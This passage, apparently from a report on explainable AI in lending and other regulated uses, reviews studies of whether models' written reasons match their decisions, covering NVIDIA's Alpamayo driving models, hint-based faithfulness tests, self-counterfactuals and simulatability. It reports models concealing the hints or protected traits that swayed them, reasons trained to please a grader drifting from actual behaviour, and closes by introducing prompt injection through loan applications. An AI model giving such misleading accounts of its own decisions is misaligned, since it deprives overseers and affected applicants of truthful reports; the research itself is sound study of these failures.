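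The finished model was accurate for its size. On 518 X-rays from a dataset it hadn't trained on, its average F1 score for five key conditions was 60.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are real and the share of real findings that the model reports. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, scored 49.4 when Myronenko and colleagues ran it, and the published score for Google's MedGemini was 48.3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because the models also differed in their training and in how testers questioned them. A fair test would compare the model with the same one trained on the same labels without the text. Given what Wu and colleagues found, it isn't safe to assume that the text helped.

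Two radiologists also tried the system on ten cases. With the full reasoning, they finished reports on abnormal X-rays in about 2.5 minutes, versus 5.5 unaided. A bare list of findings saved almost no time. But they read every case unaided first, then with the list, then with the reasoning, so they had already seen each X-ray twice by the last round. The last round also gave them a structured report to copy, which could account for much of the time saved.

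The two radiologists mostly agreed that the reasoning described the images correctly, although in one case the model mistakenly reported a tube. Results for such models in general were less favourable in a much larger project, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), which collected 103,592 spoken readings from 501 radiologists in 71 countries. The radiologists traced the relevant areas with a cursor as they talked. Experts who did not know which reasoning came from radiologists and which from leading vision-language models judged the radiologists' reasoning more accurate and better tied to the right part of the image.

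Models trained on the readings became more accurate and relied more faithfully on the image. But the readings took almost 12,000 hours to record, at an average of 6.9 minutes each, which probably explains why Myronenko and colleagues had a language model write most of theirs. Sharma and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that the most capable models can do well on medical image tests without receiving any image. Such a model could write a convincing description of a chest X-ray based only on what chest X-rays usually show.

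### A driving model

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a better example of a model that writes out its reasoning replacing one that didn't. It extends Alpamayo-VA, which converted camera images into a planned path. For the new version, NVIDIA used Cosmos-Reason, its vision-language model for robots and vehicles, and added a planner that produces the path. This makes Alpamayo-R1 a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements as well as text. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists the released version at ten billion parameters, with eight billion in the vision-language model and two billion in the planner.

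Alpamayo-R1 explains its driving decision before it plans the driving itself. For example, it might write that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crossing, and then plan roughly six seconds of driving.

To train Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 driving video segments with reasons attached. People verified only about a tenth of them, and GPT-5 and similar models wrote the rest. The labelling model identified possible causes from the two seconds before the driver acted and used the next six seconds to determine what the driver did. The driver never gave a reason, so each label is an observer's account of why the driver acted. Alpamayo-R1 learned to produce this kind of account for its own plans.

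To measure the effect on driving, *Alpamayo-R1* compares three ways of training the same model. The first taught it only the path. The second added short labels from a fixed list of actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and the third added full written reasons. The figures below are errors in metres over six seconds, measured from the real path to the closest of six predicted ones:

| Test | Parameters | Path only | With action labels | With written reasons |
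|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Written reasons gave the lowest error in every row, and they helped most in difficult scenes, where they reduced error by almost 13 percent. The fixed labels gave about half of that gain, and a template could turn them into sentences, so part of the benefit is available without free text. Written reasons can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. With no route given, the half-billion-parameter model with written reasons beat the three-billion-parameter model trained only on paths, but not the three-billion-parameter model trained with action labels.

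The results in simulation were more mixed. Across 75 difficult scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, but the margins of error were two to three points, so the difference could easily be chance. Writing the reasons also slowed the system down. The full system needed 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, 70 of them for the text, while the version without reasons needed 29.

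NVIDIA also found that training a model to write better reasons can make them match its driving less often. It used reinforcement learning to reward a half-billion-parameter version for reasons that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the reasons agreed with the planned path in only 53 percent of cases, down from 62 percent. When NVIDIA added a reward for agreement, the share rose to 85 percent and the planned paths became more accurate. An organisation that trained its model only to please readers could make its explanations less faithful without noticing, because they would look better.

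Agreement was weaker in independent tests of the released models. Manalu and colleagues examined scenes where Alpamayo 1.5, the next version, generated text describing a move to the left or right. The planned path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, a driving model from another team, the path matched the text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of recordings.

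This measure may underrate Alpamayo. Many of the model's reasons concern a brief nudge around an obstacle, after which the car returns to the middle of its lane, and Manalu and colleagues considered only where the path ended. NVIDIA's own check compared the text with the actions along the path, which suits a nudge better, but NVIDIA had also trained the model to satisfy that same rule.

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the car's path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated road and replaced its reasons with false ones about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have, so the text can affect the driving. But the simulator's images were unlike those Alpamayo was trained on, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to matter less on real roads.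 On real recordings, Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting the stated decision moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

Writing the reason first lets the text influence the decision, but Alpamayo's design explains why the effect is only partial. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, the planner uses the vision-language model's internal record of the camera images as well as its record of the reason. It can therefore respond to a pedestrian whether or not the text mentions one. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the decision depends only on the concept scores.

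A match between a model's words and its driving doesn't prove that the words influenced the driving either. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ORION, another driving model, whose stated intentions matched its speed better than Alpamayo's did. They inserted a text that made ORION plan to travel 0.44 metres less over three seconds. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, so ORION was responding to the text but apparently not to its meaning.

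The written reasons did respond to changes in the scene. When Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a model had named in its reason, the new reasons no longer mentioned it. However, the car's path sometimes did not match the new reason, so a reason can describe the road accurately but misdescribe the car's behavior.

### Performance, customers and regulation

Neither system appears to have been built to meet an explainability requirement. *Alpamayo-R1* is motivated by earlier models' poor performance in rare and dangerous situations. It introduces written reasoning to make driving safer and provide better training signals, and lists readable explanations as a further benefit. The launch announcement, published by Highways News as *NVIDIA launches Alpamayo family of open-source AI models*, adds that explainability is critical to trust in these vehicles.

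Customers matter too, since NVIDIA offers Alpamayo to companies that develop self-driving vehicles and advertises the written reasons as a way to inspect decisions during safety validation. Regulators may well want such evidence. But showing that a vehicle is safe enough for the road is different from telling a person why an automated system refused her a loan, because a manufacturer can show safety with test records that the public never reads.

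The stated motives for the X-ray model are to earn doctors' trust and let them check its work. Sharma and colleagues mention patient safety and regulatory oversight as reasons to understand such models. But most diagnostic software falls outside the new rights to an explanation, as discussed earlier.

These two cases show that technology developers are introducing models that write reasons, without legal pressure to do so, but they don't show why a bank or a hospital would buy one. Where performance or customer demand is already enough reason to adopt such models, an explanation duty would add another, and removing the duty would not cause a return to older models.

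### Small students and large teachers

Models with far fewer than ten billion parameters can write usable reasons. The X-ray model has three billion, the mortgage model of Cheng and colleagues has four billion, and NVIDIA's smallest driving experiments used half a billion. NVIDIA's figures for its three Alpamayo releases show what additional size brings:

| Release | Parameters | Planning error (metres) | Simulated driving score | Reasoning score |
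|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 | 0.73 | Not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 | 1.37 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 | 1.50 | 0.433 |

Between the first two releases, the planning error fell by a quarter with no increase in size. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning, among other changes. The third release is more than three times as large, but its planning error is almost the same, and the margins of error on the last two driving scores overlap.

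Model size still matters. In an earlier comparison that held the training data constant, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an 11 percent lower error for a seven-billion-parameter model than for a half-billion one. Giving the small model twenty times as much data lowered its error by 14 percent, so a developer who can't run a large model in a car can instead train a small one on more data. The written reasons may depend more on general ability than the driving does. On the reasoning test in the table, NVIDIA lists a score of 0.502 for GPT-5.5, higher than it lists for either of its own specialised models.

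The small models learned to write partly through distillation. A large teacher writes a reason for each training example, and the small student learns to reproduce it one token at a time by minimising

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p_{\text{student}}\big(e_t\mid x,\,e_{1},\dots,e_{t-1}\big)$$

where $e_t$ is the teacher's $t$-th token and $x$ is the input. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. For the X-ray model, the teacher had about 40 times as many parameters as the student.

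Reasons written by a teacher can improve answers about as much as human ones. Dhaini and colleagues put worked examples with explanations in the prompts of four language models. On tasks that involved choosing from a set of answers, explanations by a separate language model often helped, and they were competitive with human explanations where both were available. This evidence comes from prompting rather than training and concerns whether the answers were right, so it doesn't establish that a student trained on such text will describe its own decisions truthfully. The loss above rewards the student for writing what the teacher would write, which may have little to do with how the student decides.

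The teacher can be left out of the finished product. Although NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1, it now describes the released models as teachers that run in data centres. In NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026), the largest version labels new recordings with reasons and trains smaller models that can run in the vehicle. A developer can instead train the smaller model to copy only the teacher's planned paths, in which case the car may drive better but still give no reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions an earlier example, DiMA, which distilled a vision-language model's knowledge into a planner with no language model.

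So with distillation, as with concept labels, a large general model is needed to build the system but not to run it. But the students in this section are themselves general models with further training, whereas a concept bottleneck model can end up as an image network with a fixed list of phrases. Myronenko and colleagues had to train theirs to refuse photographs that weren't X-rays and questions such as what the capital of France is, and they warn that their refusal examples were not comprehensive. A three-billion-parameter model is less capable at unrelated tasks than a much larger one, but it is still a general model.

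A developer who wanted a model that only writes explanations for one task could go back to the bird network's approach and train a small model from scratch on a teacher's explanations of that task. The small model would learn the sentences it needs without the teacher's general knowledge. This might work for the clinic's checklist or a lender's standard grounds for refusal, where the same few reasons recur, but a template already works in those cases.

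## Whether stated reasons are faithful, and whether larger models do better

Much of the training described so far teaches a model to write the reasons a person or a larger model would give, whether or not those reasons determine its decisions. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that training is not the only cause of this problem, because a language model has no way to inspect how it produced an answer.

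### The argument that language models cannot explain themselves

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The model runs again and chooses each word of the explanation the same way it chose each word of the refusal. Sarkar argues that a true explanation would draw on the parameters, training data or internal activity that produced the refusal. If the model cannot access that information while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the decision and the reason in a single prompt may lead to a better-argued answer, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the model still generates the reason the same way it generates any other text.

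Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. People can easily mistake it for a real explanation. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it.

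Sarkar still finds such text useful for prompting people to think critically, and suggests that chatbots introduce it with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour. Text with that disclaimer might suit an office worker who wants a second opinion, but it would not suit a lender, which must give applicants its actual reasons.

Sarkar's argument holds only if the model cannot access the relevant information. But a language model writes each new word using the internal record it has computed for the earlier words in the conversation, including the loan application and the refusal. Some of what led to the refusal is therefore still available when the model writes its explanation, and testing is needed to find out whether that explanation is accurate. Sarkar also accepts LIME and SHAP as true explanations, although both can work only by observing how a model's output changes with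 its input. By that standard, a self-explanation that correctly describes how the output would change should count too.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing whether an explanation accurately describes how the model decides from testing whether the explanation's text influenced the decision. A refusal letter written after the decision can be accurate without having influenced it, and explanation duties mainly concern accuracy.

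### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate by adding a known influence to the input and checking whether the model mentions it. For example, they might add "an expert favours answer B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to B, the remark probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would include the remark.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that such hints swayed language models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to two models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

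Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with several different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a written hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7 percent of cases. The rate ran from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied just as widely with the kind of hint:

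| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged rule-breaking much more often than they acknowledged social pressure. A note in a bank's file that an experienced colleague distrusts the applicant is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, and it is the kind of influence she would want to know about.

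Young concludes that training method and model family matter more for faithfulness than size does. In a linear fit, parameter count explained only 7 percent of the variation in faithfulness, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. However, Young did not test training method directly, since no two models differed only in training.

The result for size also depends on how one counts parameters. Several of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Young counted only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The five models with more than 100 billion total parameters averaged 79.6 percent, while the six with 32 billion or fewer averaged 64.4 percent. The larger models differ from the smaller ones in many other ways, so this gap doesn't prove that size helps, but it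 weakens the claim that size hardly matters.

Comparing models within one family should show the effect of size more clearly. OLMo 3, from the research institute AI2, scored 56.9 percent with 7 billion parameters, and its successor OLMo 3.1 scored 81.0 percent with 32 billion. But under Young's second judging method, a keyword search followed by a panel of three other language models, the smaller model scored higher, at 80.2 percent to the larger model's 71.9 percent. The wording of the hints also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the 2025 study, and Young thinks this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

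Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, found that whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on where the cue appears. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Every model mentioned this less often when the information came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 but 77 for OLMo 3.1, which had come third in Young's main ranking. All 15 models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. A lender's system would probably retrieve much of an applicant's file through tools, so a test that puts hints in the prompt could overstate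 how often the system discloses what influenced its decisions.

Applicants would normally see only a model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that they left it out because the prompt asked them only to select an answer. A lender would have to request the reasons explicitly and then test the text that applicants receive.

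Hint tests also can't measure faithfulness when models ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this objection and adds that newer models increasingly resist such manipulation. A model that ignores every planted hint could still misdescribe how it weighs an applicant's income.

### Self-written counterfactuals

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would change its answer. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by making that change and seeing whether the answer changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used checks of this kind in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

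Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used the method to study size. A model first labelled a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the review as little as possible so that the label would change, and finally classified the edited review. The share of edits that reversed the label is the flip rate. A second task used pairs of sentences, and the model had to judge whether one followed from the other. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from two families, and the largest did far better than the smallest:

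| Task | Family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% (1 billion) | 89.3% (70 billion) |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% (1.5 billion) | 87.3% (72 billion) |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% (1 billion) | 88.5% (70 billion) |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% (1.5 billion) | 93.6% (72 billion) |

Across all the settings, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 11.9 percentage points. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about 6.1 doublings, so the trend implies a gain of about 73 points. The smallest Llama model averaged 12 percent on the two tasks, which gives a prediction of 85 percent for the largest, compared with its actual average of 88.9 percent. One more doubling at the same rate would take the largest model to 100.8 percent, which is impossible.

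Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that cannot exceed 100 percent. On this curve, each doubling in size doubles the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. The odds therefore grow in proportion to size. A flip rate of 12 percent corresponds to odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. For a model 70 times as large, the odds are about 9.5, which converts back to a flip rate of

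$$\frac{9.5}{1+9.5}\approx 0.90$$

The next doubling, to 140 billion parameters, would bring the rate to about 95 percent, and the one after that to 97 percent. Each doubling adds less because fewer failures remain.

The levelling off may begin at even smaller model sizes. With the simplest prompt, Llama's flip rate on film reviews rose from 3.0 percent at 1 billion parameters to 79.9 percent at 8 billion, but only to 82.4 percent at 70 billion. On the sentence pairs, Qwen's flip rate fell slightly, from 94.7 percent at 32 billion to 93.7 percent at 72 billion.

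A high flip rate doesn't show that a model can report how it decides. Changing "dull" to "delightful" would probably reverse the label from any competent classifier. The simplest prompt for the film reviews even refers to "the classifier" and never tells the model that it made the decision itself. A large model could therefore succeed just by writing a favourable review, and a very small one could fail because it edits badly.

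Having Llama edit reviews that Qwen had classified, and the reverse, would help to separate editing skill from self-knowledge. If these edits flipped decisions as often as the models' own edits did, the flip rate would be measuring editing skill. Kalyvas and colleagues did not make this comparison. The nearest thing to a sign of self-knowledge is that, in 12 of 20 settings, flip rates were highest when the original decision and the edit were part of the same conversation.

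One of their variations shows how an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. The model first listed the words behind its decision and then edited only those. In most settings, a larger share of the edits were in passages that human annotators had marked as important. But for the three largest Qwen models, the flip rate dropped on both tasks. On film reviews, the 32-billion-parameter model's edits matched the human markings 60 percent of the time, up from 43 percent, while its flip rate dropped from 92 to 82 percent.

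A counterfactual is useful to a lender whether or not it comes from the model's self-knowledge, because the lender can test it by rerunning the application with the stated change before sending the letter.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Someone who understands how a model decides should be able to predict its decisions in similar cases. Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues use this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In their experiments, one language model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model, the predictor, sees that case and decision and then guesses what the first model decided in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

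The measure is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. Suppose a predictor correctly guesses 70 percent of a lender's other decisions without explanations and 79 percent with them. The NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

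Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. In six of the seven datasets, the cases came from existing records and differed in at most two features. This avoided absurd cases, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary, which can arise when a researcher changes one fact in isolation. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The table gives the results for a selection of models, with the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them:

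| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | Not given |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
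| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The best explanations thus removed about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently cannot be predicted perfectly. But a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent, more than twice the actual figure, so most of the remaining errors have another cause.

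The gain also depends on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate one, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, an NSG of only about 23 percent, because it could already predict most decisions without help. All the predictors were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much an applicant or an auditor would learn.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the highly misleading explanations in a dilemma about a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so it sacrificed the men both times and violated the principle it had cited. The rates in the table slightly overstate the harm from such explanations, because some of the predictors might have guessed wrong anyway.

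Moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes. For all four Gemma models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. When models predicted people's incomes, however, changes to race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation. Changes to education and occupation did so more often. This is some reassurance that models do not systematically hide their use of protected characteristics, but it is an average. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither. Most explanations of loan decisions also omitted the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in them.

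For the Qwen models, explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the raw reasoning did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. In Young's study, the models' final answers revealed much less than their reasoning, but those models had not been asked to explain themselves.

### A reply to Sarkar

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. They replaced each self-explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The replacements did worse for all five model families, which suggests that self-explanations are more than plausible text. The average NSG for GPT-5 models was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 percentage points.

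This counts against Sarkar's claim that a self-explanation cannot reflect the process behind the output. Some information about that process does reach the explanation, and the Gemma result suggests that models don't get it only by rereading their earlier reasoning, because the Gemma models wrote none.

But the advantage is modest. The outsiders' explanations provided about 90 percent of the benefit, so any capable model might have told the predictors most of what they learned. The rest need not come from introspection. A model that has learned to associate short employment with resignations will tend to both use that association and write about it, without examining itself. An applicant would still benefit, because she would learn something true about how the model decides.

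### Why studies of size disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that NSG clearly rose with size only among the smaller models. Qwen 3's NSG rose at every step, from 11.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6 percent at 32 billion. Gemma 3's rose from 17.5 to 36.5 percent between 1 and 4 billion and then stayed about level. Among the proprietary models, whose sizes are secret, the more capable versions did not consistently score higher. Gemini 3 Flash outscored Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 33.8 percent, outscored Claude Opus 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference. The experiments date from January 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

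Other studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as faithful | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Explanations mention added words that change the decision | Larger models do better |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit reverses its decision | Large gain that levels off |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations help to predict similar decisions | Gain among small models only |
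| Young | Reasoning acknowledges a hint | Weak, and depends on how one counts |
| Matton and colleagues | Explanations cite the concepts that affect the answer | Larger models do worse |

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares the parts of the input that matter to a model's answer with those that matter to its explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe the paper's results on model size as mixed.

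Siegel and colleagues have the broadest evidence, from tests of 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a word into the input and checked whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. Describing the building as "grayish" raised the model's probability of answering yes from 0.2 to 93.8 percent, but its explanation did not mention the word.

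Simply counting such omissions is a poor test, because a model could get full marks by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation between mentioning a word and the word's effect on the decision. If an explanation mentions a fraction $a$ of the words that matter and a fraction $b$ of those that don't, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(a-b)}{\sqrt{(ak+b)\big((1-a)k+(1-b)\big)}}$$

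where $k$ is the number of words that matter for each one that doesn't. Suppose a model mentions 60 percent of the words that matter and 20 percent of the others. If half of the inserted words matter, the correlation is 0.41. If only one in twenty matters, it is 0.21, although the model explains itself exactly as well as before. Two studies can therefore give the same model very different scores just because they altered the input differently. Siegel and colleagues also devised a measure without this flaw, and on that measure the advantage of larger models was clearest.

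The range of models tested also affects the result. A study that includes models of half a billion parameters will find a strong effect of size, since those models struggle to follow instructions at all. Matton and colleagues compared only three models from two companies (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so their study cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

Their questions were also unusually sensitive. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70 percent of the time, and it never gave gender as a reason. Developers train newer models more heavily to avoid prejudiced language. That could make a model less likely to mention gender without reducing gender's influence on its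 choices, so a more capable model might score worse on these questions and better on others.

Some of the disagreement comes from tests of whether the written reasoning influences the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. A larger model can easily do badly on this test even if its stated reasons are accurate, because it can answer more questions correctly without any written reasoning.

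Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When the models were judging whether a film review was favourable, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88 percent of the time and the answer of the newer GPT-5.4 0.1 percent of the time. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains the difference. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they classified at least one model's training partly by how it behaved in the tests, and some of the reported accuracies are implausibly low. The test also penalises a model for giving more than one sufficient reason. If an applicant's debts and her missed payments are each enough for a refusal, deleting either one from the reasoning leaves the decision unchanged, even though both are true reasons.

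The studies suggest that a lender using a language model to make and explain decisions should avoid the smallest models. Models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters achieve most of the measured gain in faithfulness, and there is little evidence that the largest models would give more faithful explanations. So a duty to give faithful reasons pushes lenders towards the most capable models much less than a duty to give fluent reasons might.

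### Training a model to explain itself accurately

Developers can also train a model to give accurate explanations, instead of hoping that a larger one will. The difficulty is finding correct explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, get approximate ones from the model's own behaviour. They hide each word of the input in turn and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls:

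$$I(w)=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $x$ is the input and $x_{-w}$ is the input without the word $w$. In "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" probably has the largest effect on a negative label. The model then learns to name that word when someone asks for the most important one.

Doi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in this way. When they removed the word that the larger model named as most important in a social media post, its answer changed 25.5 percent of the time, up from 14.0 percent before training. When the model chose a word change meant to reverse its answer, the change worked 59.5 percent of the time, up from 30.3 percent. On sentence pairs, however, the larger model's success rate with such changes fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent. Training on correct answers to the same tasks, without explanations, mostly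 had little effect on the scores or lowered them. The improved scores are still low, partly because changing one word often isn't enough to reverse a decision.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compare training with size more directly. They trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance that a pattern of activity responds to the names of cities. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions without training, and a trained copy scored 76. A 70-billion-parameter model with similar training scored 74 at best. On a harder test that used Llama 3.1 8B's complete internal state, the smaller trained model scored 50 and the larger one 34.

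The larger model was at a disadvantage because it had to work with the smaller model's internal activity translated into its own format. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, described its successor as well as the successor described itself, so being similar to the model being explained may matter more than being the same model. Describing internal features is also very different from giving the reasons in a refusal letter. But Li and colleagues found the same advantage when the models had to predict how removing part of the input would change the answer, which is much closer to what an applicant needs.

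Prompting seems to be a poor substitute for training. When Basu and Chakraborty prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary, the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

The effect of ordinary training is less clear. Mayne and colleagues tracked NSG through OLMo 3's development and found that it rose during the later stages, reaching 34.3 percent in the final 32-billion-parameter version. But Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The studies measured faithfulness differently, and their results may not hold for other models.

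*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes rewarding faithfulness directly by using the tests as training objectives. The developer changes the factors in the input that a model's reasoning presents as decisive, and rewards the model if its new answer is the one the reasoning implies. Mayne and colleagues also suggest using NSG as a training objective.

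Such a reward can change the decisions as well as the explanations. If a model says it refused an applicant because of her debts but was really responding to her postcode, training can make it either mention the postcode or start deciding by debts. Either would make the explanation more faithful, and the lender would probably prefer the second. But the model may learn to give faithful explanations only for the kinds of changes that the test includes. To detect this, a lender would need to keep some checks out of training, such as pairs of applications that differ only in religion.

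This kind of training also requires modifying the model. A lender can do that with a small open-weight model on its own computers, but it can modify the largest proprietary models only as far as their developers allow.

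## Risks added when a general model makes the decision

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a rented large language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the letter. Even if every letter described the decision faithfully, the new system could fail in ways the scorecard can't.

### Text that works as an instruction

The scorecard takes in a few numbers, so an applicant can lie about her income but can't change how the lender adds up the points. A language model receives the lender's instructions and the application as a single text, so it may follow instructions in the application as if the lender had written them, which security specialists call prompt injection.

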